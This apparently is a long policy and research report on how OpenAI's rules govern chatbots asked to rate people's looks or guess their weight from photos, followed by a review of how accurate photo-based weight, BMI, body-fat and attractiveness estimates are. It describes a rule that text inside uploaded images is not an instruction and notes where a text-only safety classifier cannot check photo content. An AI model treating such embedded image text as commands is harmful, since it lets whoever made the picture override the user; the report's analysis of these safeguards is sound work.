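Adults have no equivalent protection. OpenAI forbids harassment and promoting or facilitating disordered eating, whatever the user's age. Neither rule stops adults from uploading photos of themselves and asking for a score or a weight guess, and the policy does not mention such requests.

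One clause in the privacy section of OpenAI's rules could cover more than the company probably intends. It forbids customers to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including through social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, this covers rating someone's face out of ten, because that evaluates a person by a personal trait. Nearby rules on facial recognition databases and on using someone's likeness apply only where the person has not consented. This clause has no exception for consent, so it may still apply when users upload photos of themselves.

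That reading seems too strict, though. OpenAI introduces the list as a protection for "the privacy of others", and its examples suggest institutions sorting people into categories. A woman who asks about her own looks is not invading anyone's privacy. The clause fits much better when someone uploads photos of everyone in the office and asks for a ranking.

The policy also binds companies that build products on OpenAI's models. It forbids automating high-stakes decisions in insurance, employment and medicine without human review, so an insurer could not let a model estimate applicants' BMI from photos and set their premiums on its own. An app that used a body-fat estimate to give the kind of tailored advice that requires a licence would need to involve a licensed professional. A face-rating app that gives low scores and then sells treatments might break the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities,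 but OpenAI doesn't define the term, and the app's approach would be hard to distinguish from plenty of ordinary cosmetics advertising.

Customers who break these rules can lose access to OpenAI's services. Removing access is a reasonable way to deal with a harasser, but it would not help someone anxious about their own body. What happens to that person depends on how OpenAI wants the model to reply.

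### How ChatGPT should answer an adult

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody in a conversation can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even an indirect cue can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as it can at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

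OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the model should not be abusive by default, but that a user's request to be roasted generally overrides that default. An adult who uploads a selfie and asks for jokes at his own expense should therefore usually get them.

People who ask a chatbot to "rate me really harshly" often intend to believe the rating, unlike people who ask for a roast, who know that the insults are exaggerated. It is reasonable to let users choose the tone, but asking for harshness adds no new evidence about the face. If the chatbot lowers a 6 to a 4 on request, the number no longer predicts what anybody thinks of the photo.

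An app's developer can overrule its users. A gym could instruct the model never to comment on members' bodies, and a rating app could instruct it to score every photo. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that overly restrictive developers will be less competitive. Even if that's true, competition seems a poor check on apps that judge bodies too readily, since people who want a score will choose an app that gives one.

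By default, text inside an image does not count as an instruction. If someone uploads a screenshot with "be brutal" written across it, the model should treat those words as part of the picture and be brutal only if the user asks for that in the message itself.

The rules that apply to weight estimates are more general. OpenAI lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information" among the errors a model may make while trying to help. It says models can reduce the damage by expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. For a weight guess, that would mean giving a range and asking for the person's height, much as supporters of candour recommend.

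A model that cannot do part of what a user asks should also make that clear and attempt the rest. If a man uploads a head-and-shoulders photo and asks how much he weighs and whether his collar is too tight, the model should tell him that the photo is not enough to judge his weight, rather than give a vague answer about height and build. It should then answer the question about the collar.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the specification, on 18 August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Questions about bodies often contain such premises. If someone writes "I've got so fat, what should I wear to hide it?", a chatbot that only recommends a loose shirt has accepted that they have gained weight. It could recommend the shirt and also mention that it can't tell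 from one photo whether they have.

Changes to style can work against such rules. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Most users will welcome that, but an honest weight estimate needs a caveat giving its margin of error.

### Distress and false beliefs

In the 27 October 2025 update to its rules, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how to respond to people who express distress or ungrounded beliefs. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

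OpenAI did not mention body dysmorphic disorder in its summary of that change, but the advice would suit many people who have it. If a woman is convinced that her jaw is deformed, the model could acknowledge how distressing that is without agreeing that anything is wrong with her jaw. This is close to what Emily Hemendinger tells friends and relatives to do. She also tells them to avoid saying "you look fine", but a rule against reinforcing inaccurate ideas doesn't forbid such reassurance, so a model could follow OpenAI's advice and still reassure the same person twenty times in an evening.

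The same update added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Repeatedly asking a chatbot whether one's nose looks normal is arguably a form of reliance. But OpenAI's examples concern emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, so it is unclear whether the company had such cases in mind.

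OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares its products for adults and teenagers. For adults in general, the instructions are to balance safety, helpfulness and autonomy and to avoid contributing to risk, harm or illegal activity. The comparison does not mention appearance, but it does mention that adults in the United States can connect their Apple Health data to ChatGPT. If those data include a recent weight, that measurement would serve a user better than a guess from a photo.

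When the 34-year-old woman in the green shirt asks "Do I look fat?", the candid reply fits the rules for adults best because it answers her question, makes its uncertainty clear and explains how to check the figure. The descriptive reply also seems acceptable because it gives her useful facts and makes clear that it is withholding a verdict. A flat refusal is harder to reconcile with a specification meant to maximise users' autonomy, at least if she shows no sign of distress.

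OpenAI warns, however, that its public specification may not include every detail of what the company intends, and that its models do not yet fully match the specification. OpenAI could have a more specific internal rule about photos of adults.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI is much more specific about users under 18. Its Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025 opposed appearance ratings, body comparisons and restrictive diet coaching for teenagers. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, asks regulators to require safety policies for minors. It says that, at a minimum, AI systems should not "reinforce harmful body ideals and behaviours through appearance ratings or restrictive diet coaching".

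The European version no longer includes body comparisons. The omission may not be deliberate, because the sentence continues with "and age-restricted goods", as if someone had merged two items in a hurry.

OpenAI's sentence could mean that chatbots should never rate a teenager's appearance, because any rating reinforces harmful ideals, or only that they should avoid ratings that do reinforce them. Under the second reading, a friendly 9 out of 10 might be allowed. The stricter reading is more workable. If a chatbot gave high scores freely and withheld low ones, teenagers would soon learn that a refusal meant a low score. A high score also teaches teenagers to treat looks as something a machine can grade, and the score may be lower if they ask again a month later.

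A blueprint for regulators is not an instruction to a model. The instructions came on 18 December 2025, when OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and trusted resources;
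- treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults;
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The announcement also lists body image and disordered eating among the subjects that call for "extra care". OpenAI describes the principles as consistent with its blueprint, which suggests that it intends ChatGPT to decline appearance ratings for teenagers. But extra care is a weaker requirement than refusal. OpenAI's release notes list what the model should refuse to take part in with teenagers, including self-harm, dangerous activities and substance misuse, and body image isn't on that list.

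The commitments suggest fairly clearly that if a 16-year-old asks for a score, the chatbot should decline and explain that it doesn't rate anyone's looks at that age, so that the user doesn't take the refusal personally. It could ask what prompted the question and, if the user seems upset, suggest talking to someone they trust. It should not lecture the user about self-esteem, which many teenagers would find condescending.

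The blueprint's wording doesn't cover requests for weight estimates, which are neither appearance ratings nor diet coaching, but the instruction to take extra care with body image presumably does. Caution is also warranted because even an accurate estimate would be misleading if a teenager's BMI were judged by adult thresholds. Doctors compare it with that of others of the same age and sex.

OpenAI went further with the product it launched on 18 August. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the product now reminds teenagers not to share private or sensitive images, and that OpenAI was adding notifications related to eating disorders for parents who have linked their accounts. The announcement's picture shows the reminder appearing before a teenager shares a photo of handwritten maths notes, though a full-length selfie would seem a more relevant example. The reminder concerns what the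 user reveals in the image. If a teenager dismisses it and shares the photo, the model's other rules govern how it responds.

These rules can also affect adults. OpenAI applies the teenage version by default when it is not confident of a user's age, and it says that people who use ChatGPT without logging in also get more protective treatment. A woman of 30 might get a score for one photo while logged in and a refusal for another while logged out. If she doesn't know about the age rule, she may wonder whether something in the second photo caused the refusal.

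### A filter for harmful body ideals

OpenAI has written policies that other companies can use in their apps for teenagers. One of the six it released on 24 March 2026 covers "harmful body ideals and behaviors", as it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download to check content against written rules.

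OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* describes how to use its policies. A developer gives the model a policy and the content to check, such as a draft reply. The model classifies the content using the policy's labels and examples. The developer chooses what happens for each label, such as blocking the draft immediately or sending it to a person for review. Each policy comes with test cases, so a developer who adds a line about weight guesses can check whether the change has made the filter worse at its original job.

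OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the model as a text classifier. That is enough to catch many bad replies, such as "You're a 4, but you'd be a 6 with a slimmer face," which is objectionable whatever the photo shows. For replies that depend on the photo, a developer would need a separate check on the image. A text filter can't determine whether the person pictured looks about 14 or about 40, or whether "the shirt is tight at the waist" is an accurate answer to a question about fit or a gratuitous remark about someone's body.

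There is some evidence about how well the model applies written policies, though not about this policy. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test, run by OpenAI itself, in which the model had to apply several policies to the same text. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than GPT-5 in its thinking mode. A high score would show that the model can follow a policy, but an app's results would still depend on what its policy contained.

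Promptfoo's *Teen Safety Plugins* includes a published test, "harmful-body-ideals", that suggests what such a policy might contain. It checks whether a chatbot that teenagers use shames their bodies or ranks them by "hotness" or against their peers. The chatbot may still offer "body-neutral encouragement", suggest support from a carer or doctor, and help with sport or balanced nutrition. A reply can fail for its tone alone. Promptfoo does not present the test as a copy of OpenAI's policy, and the two may not forbid the same things despite the shared name.

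Developers do not have to use OpenAI's policies. OpenAI calls them a starting point, encourages developers to adapt them, and says they do not reflect the full extent of its own internal rules. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, said they help set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem", but they will affect only the apps whose developers adopt them. The developer of a face-rating app has little reason to do so, because a filter that blocked ratings would disable the app's main function.

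### What OpenAI tests

System cards have covered this subject since the 2023 card for GPT-4V, which OpenAI trained to refuse ungrounded inferences about people. Scoring a face doesn't necessarily involve such an inference, since the features are visible in the photo. GPT-5.3 scored all 102 faces in the 2026 Qoves study, so it did not generally refuse to rate looks there.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has included tests for users under 18 in its system cards. The tests cover areas including eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content, but OpenAI does not name appearance ratings. The eating-disorder tests may include questions about body image, but a model could handle every request about purging or extreme diets correctly and still rate a 15-year-old girl's appearance as 6 out of 10.

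OpenAI's own tests matter more because its usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase they don't define. The ban may be aimed at people who attack the safeguards, but a cautious researcher could read it as covering an experiment that tests whether the rule works by checking if ChatGPT rates teenagers' photos.

The table sets out OpenAI's rules by document.

| OpenAI document and date | Adults | Minors | Appearance ratings | Weight estimates | Open points |
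|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies, effective 20 November 2026 | No harassment; no promotion of disordered eating | No shaming or stigmatising of body type or appearance; no promotion of unhealthy dieting or exercise | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Whether a score counts as classifying someone by personal traits |
| Model Spec, October 2025, with later updates | User's wishes override many defaults | OpenAI can set different rules by age | A request for a roast generally outranks the default against abuse | Express uncertainty; admit what the model cannot do | Whether repeated reassurance counts as reliance |
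| Under-18 Principles, December 2025, updated August 2026 | Apply when age is uncertain | Safety first; extra care with body image and disordered eating | Probably decline, judging by the blueprints | Extra care presumably applies | Whether extra care means refusal |
| Teen Safety Blueprint, November 2025, and European version, May 2026 | Outside their scope | No restrictive diet coaching | Should not reinforce harmful body ideals | Wording does not cover them | Whether a flattering score is acceptable |
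| "Harmful body ideals and behaviors" policy, March 2026 | Outside its scope | Optional filter for developers' apps | Depends on the labels and the developer's settings | Depends on the labels and the developer's settings | How to check the photo itself |
| Under-18 tests in system cards, from August 2026 | Outside their scope | Cover eating disorders, among other areas | Not among the areas OpenAI names | Not among the areas OpenAI names | Whether the eating-disorder tests include questions about looks |

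## How accurate estimates of weight, BMI and body fat from photos are

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should express uncertainty where it may be wrong. How much uncertainty it should express about a weight guess depends on how far off such guesses usually are. Researchers have measured this error for programs built to estimate weight or body fat from photos, and for doctors, nurses and others who judge by eye. They have barely studied the general chatbots that most people ask.

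### What one photo cannot show

Without an object of known size in the photo, a small error in estimating height leads to a large error in estimating weight. A woman who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 70 kg has a BMI of 24.2. A second woman of exactly the same shape who is 5% taller, at about 1.79 m, would look the same in a photo against a plain wall if she stood 5% further from the camera. But she would weigh 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.16, times as much, which is 81 kg. Her BMI would be 25.4, just above the usual threshold for overweight.

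A program that gets someone's height wrong by 5% will get their weight wrong by about 16%, but their BMI by only 5%. Body-fat percentage in principle doesn't depend on scale. Photos are therefore less suited to estimating weight than BMI, although users probably ask for weight more often.

A user can remove most of this problem by typing in their height. *Digital Scale*, a study of BMI estimates from smartphone photos, also suggests including an object of known size in the picture, such as a sheet of paper or a credit card. The object has to be as far from the camera as the body is. If someone stands 2 m from the camera and holds a card 20 cm in front of their body, the card looks 11% larger than it should. A program that used the card for scale would underestimate the person's height by 10% and their weight by 27%.

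Clothes hide the body's outline even when the photo's scale is right. A Korean team built a system that estimates BMI from front, side and back photos, and tested it on people in five outfits. When people stood with their arms at their sides, its average error was 1.7 BMI units in a close-fitting measuring suit, 2.7 in one set of summer clothes and 4.8 in another. Pose generally mattered less than clothing.

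Camera distance also changes the apparent shape of the body. If someone's stomach is 10 cm nearer to the camera than their shoulders, it looks 11% larger in proportion when the shoulders are 1 m away, but only 3% larger at 3 m. A person can therefore look heavier in a photo taken at arm's length than in one taken from across the room.

Body fat is hard to judge from shape alone because muscle is denser than fat. Two men could have identical outlines and a volume of 75 litres each, but weigh 78.8 kg and 78.0 kg. Siri's equation, a standard formula for converting body density into fat percentage, would give about 21% for the heavier man and 26% for the lighter one. Photos contain other clues, such as visible muscle and where the fat sits, but a program can only infer body fat from them. Heymsfield, who worked with Majmudar on research into body-fat estimates from phone photos, told Athletech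 News that camera apps typically build a 3D avatar and put its measurements into equations.

### Programs built for the task

*Face-to-BMI* (Kocabey, Camurcu and colleagues, 2017) tried to estimate BMI from ordinary online photos using only faces, while the Korean system and *Digital Scale* use the whole body. Two other systems estimate body fat. Majmudar and colleagues tested one, and Zhou and Metwally (2026) describe the other, Google's PhotoScan, in *Seeing beyond BMI*. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors, which are the average gap between the estimate and the true value, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

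| System | People or images | What the program received | True value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocabey and colleagues | 4,206 faces, 838 of them for testing | One face | Height and weight from Reddit posts | Reported as a correlation of 0.65 |
| Korean system (2023) | 1,000 people | Front, side and back photos | Recorded height and weight | 3.12 BMI units, about 9 kg at 1.70 m |
| *Digital Scale* | 84,963 images of 25,353 people, before filtering | One full-body photo | Reported weight and height | 2.56 BMI units, or 7.29 kg |
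| Majmudar and colleagues | 134 adults | Front and back photos | DXA | 2.16 percentage points of body fat |
| Zhou and Metwally | 132 people | Photos plus sex, height, weight and BMI | DXA | 2.13 percentage points of body fat |

Kocabey and colleagues took the faces from before-and-after pictures that people had posted with their weights. A correlation of 0.65 means that the program ranked faces by BMI much better than chance, but it doesn't give the error in kilograms. It probably also overstates the program's ability, because more than half the faces belonged to people with a BMI above 30, some far above, and people who differ greatly are easier to rank. Only seven faces were of underweight people. The researchers called the results "noisy at the individual level" and recommended the tool for comparing populations.

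The *Digital Scale* figures come from photos that suited the program. The developers removed 16% of the images, mostly because the person took up too little of the picture, but also because of unusual poses or high camera angles. When they tested the program with only the upper part of the body visible, the average error rose to 8.41 kg. With only the face visible, as in many profile pictures, it rose to 10.38 kg.

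The people in these photos were also unusual in that they had joined a weight-loss programme, and the reported errors imply a typical BMI of roughly 32. Referees checked the weights against photos of each person's scale, but participants reported their own heights, so some of the apparent error may come from misreported heights.

Accuracy on unfamiliar photos matters more for everyday use. The program's error rose to 13.4% on such photos, while the error of a smaller version of the same network rose much more, from 11.7% to 23.1%. Further training on some of the new photos brought the larger version's error back down to 8.6%. Part of its accuracy therefore came from learning who was in one collection of photos, how far away they stood, and what they wore.

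A very low error from a small study deserves caution. *Digital Scale* lists earlier systems with average errors from 1.20 to 3.76 BMI units. The lowest came from silhouettes of 161 people and the highest from ordinary photos of 2,950 people. Some systems relied on celebrities' listed weights, which may be out of date or flattering.

When the Korean team also gave its system each person's true height, the average error rose from 3.12 to 4.27 BMI units. Height is useful for estimating weight, so the increase is probably due to how the team trained the version that used height.

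The photos evidently still give the programs some useful information. The 226 adults in *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images* had an average BMI of 28.7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.6. If BMI followed a bell curve in that group, a program that ignored the photos and always answered 28.7 would be off by about 5.3 units on average. An error of 2.5 to 3 units is about half that, though the comparison is rough because the groups differ.

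### How much of the accuracy comes from the photo

The two body-fat systems have almost the same average error, but they work from very different information. PhotoScan receives the person's sex, height, weight and BMI along with the photos. In *Beyond BMI* (2026), its developers compared it with a model that used only age, sex, height and weight, without photos. That model's average error was 3.44 points. PhotoScan's was 2.15 in the same group, somewhat more than a third lower. A smartwatch sensor that passes a weak current through the body had an average error of 2.91 points.

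When a woman uploads a photo to a chatbot without giving her height or weight, the chatbot has less information than PhotoScan had about its volunteers, so PhotoScan's 2.13-point figure should not be quoted to her as the accuracy of "AI body-fat estimates from photos". A scale and a tape measure would give her much of the information that PhotoScan relied on.

Majmudar's system is better evidence of what photos alone can show, because it used a front and a back view. But staff took the pictures, and the participants wore minimal, close-fitting clothes and stood with their arms away from their sides. The result shows that body shape contains a good deal of information about fat under these conditions, but it is little evidence of how accurate an estimate from a mirror selfie in a jumper would be. Amazon, which employed several of the researchers, sold the method as part of its Halo product.

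Other results are weaker. *Multimodal AI for Body Fat Estimation* (2025) describes an image-based model trained on only 282 images, with a root-mean-square error of 4.44 points. This measure gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does, and is never smaller. If the errors followed a bell curve, 4.44 would correspond to a mean absolute error of about 3.5. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* reports a root-mean-square error of 5.54 points, using four phone photos of each of 119 people.

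### What is known about general chatbots

There appears to be no sound published test of how well a general chatbot estimates weight, height, BMI or body fat from a photo. Such a test would compare a named model's answers with real measurements, report the prompts and count the refusals. Without one, the figures in the table cannot be applied to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

One anecdote comes from the newsletter Try This, whose writer compared ChatGPT's estimate of his body fat with a DXA scan. He found the chatbot "a bit more forgiving" and rated the method 9 out of 10 for helpfulness. One comparison can't show how often a chatbot is badly wrong. Guessing 20% for every man would also be close some of the time, and writers whose estimates were far off have less reason to recommend the method to their readers.

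*VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on the related task of estimating people's ages from their faces, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision without special training. Weight is harder to test because photos with measured weights are scarce and sensitive, while large collections of faces with known ages exist. Accuracy on age is also weak evidence of accuracy on weight, because a face looks about as old from 1 m as from 3 m, so a model can estimate age without knowing the person's size.

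Estimating the mass of food is a closer comparison, because a photo of a dish has the same problem of scale. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) tested how well two general models, one of them OpenAI's low-cost gpt-6-luna, could estimate the mass of food from one photo. Across four comparisons, gpt-6-luna's average error was between a third and a half lower than the error from guessing the same mass for every photo. Neither model had trained on the study's data, so a general model can evidently learn something about mass from its ordinary training. It may well have learned something about people's weight too.

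The food researchers also measured separately whether a model put the dishes in the right order and whether its estimates in grams were too high or too low overall. A single accuracy figure combines the two. A chatbot could likewise rank people correctly by weight but get their weights wrong. If three people weigh 60, 70 and 80 kg and it guesses 54, 63 and 72, the order is right but each guess is 10% too low. Someone who only wants to know which of two photos looks slimmer would not notice the error, but someone who wants a number would be misled.

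It is hard to predict whether a chatbot would do better or worse than *Digital Scale*. It might do worse because the chatbot's developers probably didn't train it on tens of thousands of bodies with checked weights. But it may recognise a door frame or a type of bicycle and use it to judge the person's height, and it can ask a question before answering. Newer models are also much better at many visual tasks than those of two years ago, but without measurements nobody can say how far that improvement extends to estimating weight.

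A good test would need photos that have never been online. Kocabey's face photos came from Reddit posts that gave each person's height and weight, and a chatbot may have been trained on such posts. The test would also need to account for refusals, because if a model tended to decline when the person looked heavy, its average error over the remaining photos could be misleadingly low. Testers would need to submit each photo several times, since the estimates can vary.

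Researchers might reasonably test these estimates on photos both with and without an object for scale. *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on photos of 20 weighed meals, each with a US quarter beside it. Including a coin is sensible in a laboratory, but few people do so when they photograph their bodies, so a test that always included one would exaggerate how well chatbots do with ordinary uploads.

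### How well people guess

People are not very good at estimating weight by sight either. In *The Accuracy of Visual Estimation of Body Weight in the ED*, Anglemyer, Hernandez and colleagues had hospital staff guess the weights of 394 adults in an emergency setting. Attending physicians were wrong by more than 20% for 14.7% of the patients, nurses for 15.9% and paramedics for 17.4%. For someone who weighs 70 kg, a 20% error is 14 kg. The staff had an advantage over any chatbot because they saw the patients in person.

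The patients' own estimates were off by more than 20% only 1.5% of the time. Gotkine (2024) summarises a later review of 95 studies that also found patients' estimates to be among the most accurate methods in emergency care. To give a useful figure, a chatbot should therefore usually ask what the person weighed last time, although a typed weight can also bias the chatbot's own guess toward that number.

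The same review ranked 3D cameras highly. They measure depth, which largely solves the problem of scale, and systems that use them often get 90% of their estimates within 10% of the true weight. If *Digital Scale*'s percentage errors followed a bell curve with no overall bias, only about 69% of its estimates would be that close. The two technologies were tested on different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but measuring depth should improve estimates.

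Computers and people can be about equally good at the simpler task of judging which of two people is more overweight. Kocabey and colleagues asked online workers to make this judgment from pairs of faces. Over 900 pairs, the program and the individual workers differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy. The workers did slightly better than the program when the two people had similar BMIs. However, the task doesn't require estimating weight in kilograms, so matching humans at it doesn't show that a program can estimate weight accurately.

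People tend to overestimate the weight of light bodies and underestimate the weight of heavy ones, which psychologists call contraction bias. *Body size estimation in women with anorexia nervosa and healthy controls* explains it by a mental template, an average of all the bodies someone has seen. People judge a new body against this template and place it closer to the average than it is. If someone's template has a BMI of 26 and they shift every estimate 30% of the way toward it, they will judge a BMI of 22 to be about 23 and a BMI of 30 to be about 29.

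*Perceptual Not Attitudinal Factors Predict the Accuracy of Estimating Other Women's Bodies* found contraction bias when women without an eating disorder judged other women's bodies. *What size and shape am I?* reports the same bias in people's estimates of their own size, and contrasts it with earlier research on women with a history of anorexia, who overestimated their own size more as their weight rose. *How Does Variation in the Body Composition of Both Stimuli and Participant* found the bias in men's estimates of their own size, and concluded that a proper test for men must vary muscle as well as fat.

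*Overweight but unseen*, a review, argues that people often fail to recognise overweight partly because larger bodies have come to look normal to them. Many of the studies it covers asked people to describe their own or their child's weight, and the answers may reflect feelings as much as perception. But studies that used pictures for comparison also found that underestimation was very common.

Estimates can also depend on the sex of the person judging and the person being judged. In *Misalignment between perceptual boundaries and weight categories reflects a new normal*, women were more likely than men to underestimate the weight of overweight men. A chatbot learns partly from captions and comments that people wrote, so it could pick up their idea of "average build" and their mistakes, but whether it does is unknown.

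### What an average error hides

The way programs are trained can also pull their estimates toward the middle. Developers commonly train them to minimize squared error, as *Digital Scale* did. Suppose a photo could equally well show a person with a BMI of 23, 26 or 29. An estimate of 26 minimizes the expected squared error, but it is too high for the first person and too low for the third. The less a photo reveals, the closer the best estimate is to the average for everyone.

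The 2018 method for estimating body fat from digital images seems to pull its estimates toward the average. Its estimates for adults varied less than the DXA results, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points against 10.4. The difference was larger among the 97 children in the study, at 7.4 against 9.2. Chatbots learn differently, so they might not share this tendency, but a model that gives the most typical number when it is uncertain would produce much the same result.

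A program can have this problem and still have a low average error, because most people in a typical sample are near the middle. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, a program misses by 1.5 BMI units for 80 of them, overestimates the 10 lightest by 5 units, and underestimates the 10 heaviest by 5 units. Its average error is 2.2 units, lower than that of any BMI system in the table, even though its estimates are badly wrong for one person in five. The large errors at the two ends also cancel out, so they add no overall bias.

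An overestimate could be especially harmful to someone who is underweight, since it might suggest that nothing is wrong or that they should weigh less. The evidence is also weakest for underweight people. Kocabey's sample had only seven underweight faces, far too few to reveal such an error, and nobody in Majmudar's had a BMI below 18.5. An early analysis of Majmudar's sample did find fairly similar errors at different BMIs, averaging 2.0 points of body fat for people with a BMI under 25 and 2.5 for those over 30. Good photos may therefore limit the problem, at least across the range of bodies in that study.

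Individual estimates can be far off even when they aren't skewed toward the average. In the 3D body shape study, estimates from phone photos differed from DXA by an average of only 1.6 percentage points of body fat, after errors in opposite directions cancelled out. But 95% of individual differences were expected to fall between 9.2 points in one direction and 12.5 in the other, so a man given an estimate of 24% could be lean or have a good deal of fat.

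*Digital Scale* was off by 7.29 kg on average, and if its errors followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of its estimates would be off by over 10 kg. Its developers warn that errors of this size could move people across the thresholds doctors use. The woman of 1.70 m and 70 kg has a BMI of 24.2. On the same assumption, with an average error of 7.9%, the program would put it at 25 or above about 37% of the time, and she would be wrongly told that she was overweight.

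A candid chatbot therefore has to give a wider range than the average error suggests. In the invented candid reply to the woman in the green shirt, the chatbot estimated her BMI at about 24 and said this could easily be off by two or three, which is roughly the average error of a purpose-built system. To contain the true value 19 times out of 20, the range would need to extend about two and a half times the average error in each direction. Even with *Digital Scale*'s best percentage error, it would run from about 19 to 29. That covers most of the healthy range and nearly all of the overweight range, so it would tell her little more than she could see for herself.

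### Following one body over several weeks

Photo estimates could track changes in a person's weight if the error were the same in every photo, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high still shows a 1 kg change correctly.

Comparing photos to track someone's weight would be almost useless if the errors were unrelated from one photo to the next. Suppose the person's weight changes by 2 kg over a few weeks, and each estimate has an average error of 7.29 kg. Comparing two photos would then show a change in the wrong direction about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If 90% of the variation in errors were common to both photos, for example because the program always misjudged that person's build in the same way, the figure would fall to about 31%, which is still too high for most people to rely on the method.

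A program that pulls its estimates toward the average would also understate real changes. With the 30% pull from the earlier example, a true change of 2 kg would appear as 1.4 kg, before any other error.

Farina, Orlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Single-Image Smartphone Assessment of Total Body Fat and Abdominal Fat*, found that their method gave very consistent fat estimates when they repeated the measurement. This doesn't show that the method can track changes in a person's body, because a program that answered "25%" for everyone would be even more consistent. To show that, researchers would have to photograph people again after their bodies had changed and compare the change in the estimates with the change measured by a scale or a scan.

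Kocabey and colleagues trained their program on one photo from each person's before-and-after pair, then had it estimate that person's BMI from the other. Training on the earlier photo raised the correlation between estimated and actual BMI only from 0.65 to 0.68. They didn't test whether the program got the direction or size of each person's change right. *Digital Scale* suggests that combining photos from several dates might reduce the error when tracking relative change, but doesn't test this.

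A company may replace the model behind its chatbot between one estimate and the next. In Try This, the writer plans to have another scan and upload a new photo in a few months. If the new estimate is lower, the cause could be his training, the light in the room or a new model, and only the second scan would help him decide which.

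## What an attractiveness score measures

Unlike a weight estimate, a score of "7 out of 10" can't be checked against a true value, and its meaning is unclear. It could mean that a group of people would give the photo an average of 7, that the person looks better than 70% of others, or that one particular viewer, such as a date, would rate the person a 7.

These readings can differ widely. On the seven-point scale that Grandas and colleagues used, people's ratings averaged 3.0 and Grok's averaged 5.2, equivalent to 4.0 and 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If Grok used the longer scale in the same way, a 7 would be slightly below its average but far above the human raters' average.

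### The panel average

Researchers usually ask a panel to rate each photo and treat the average rating as the correct answer. The best-known collection of this kind, *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), has 5,500 front-facing photos of faces with neutral expressions: 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 Caucasian women and 750 Caucasian men. Most came from the internet. Sixty volunteers scored the faces from 1 to 5. About a tenth of the faces came up twice, and volunteers whose two sets of scores didn't match well enough had to rate them again.

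The people in the photos were 15 to 60 years old, but the volunteers were 18 to 27, so the "ground truth" for a 55-year-old woman is what a group of young adults thought of her. MEBeauty is a smaller but more varied collection. It has 2,550 faces from six ethnic groups, and about 300 people from different backgrounds scored each one from 1 to 10.

Programs built to score attractiveness can predict a panel's average rating very well. *SynergyNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 with the SCUT-FBP5500 averages and an average error of 0.20 points on the five-point scale. But its test faces came from the same collection as its training faces and were scored by the same 60 people. In *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025), Hamel and Busch trained a program on SCUT-FBP5500, and its typical error rose from about 9% of the scale to about 15% when they tested it on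 MEBeauty. *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming* (2025) reports that every method it tested did much worse on MEBeauty, and attributes this to both the shortage of training photos and the diversity of the faces.

A new panel may also disagree with the old one. *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness*, which used 400 faces, found a correlation of only 0.50 between the average scores from raters over 40 and under 40, and 0.61 between men's and women's averages. Small panels give noisy averages, which could explain part of this disagreement. *360 Degrees of Facial Perception*, by contrast, found correlations above 0.95 between men's and women's averages.

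### Shared and private taste

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, and some from real differences in taste. To separate them, researchers have people rate the same faces twice. If a man gives a face a high mark both times and most other raters give it a low one, he probably likes it more than they do. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this method to calculate a "beholder index", the share of people's stable preferences that is personal rather than shared.

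Estimates of the shared part of people's taste in faces range from about half to 60%. Grandas and colleagues cite Hönekopp's work and *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* for the higher figure. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* summarises Hönekopp's result as about half, and adds that the result depended considerably on how varied the faces were. That makes sense, because people agree more easily about faces that differ a lot than about ordinary ones.

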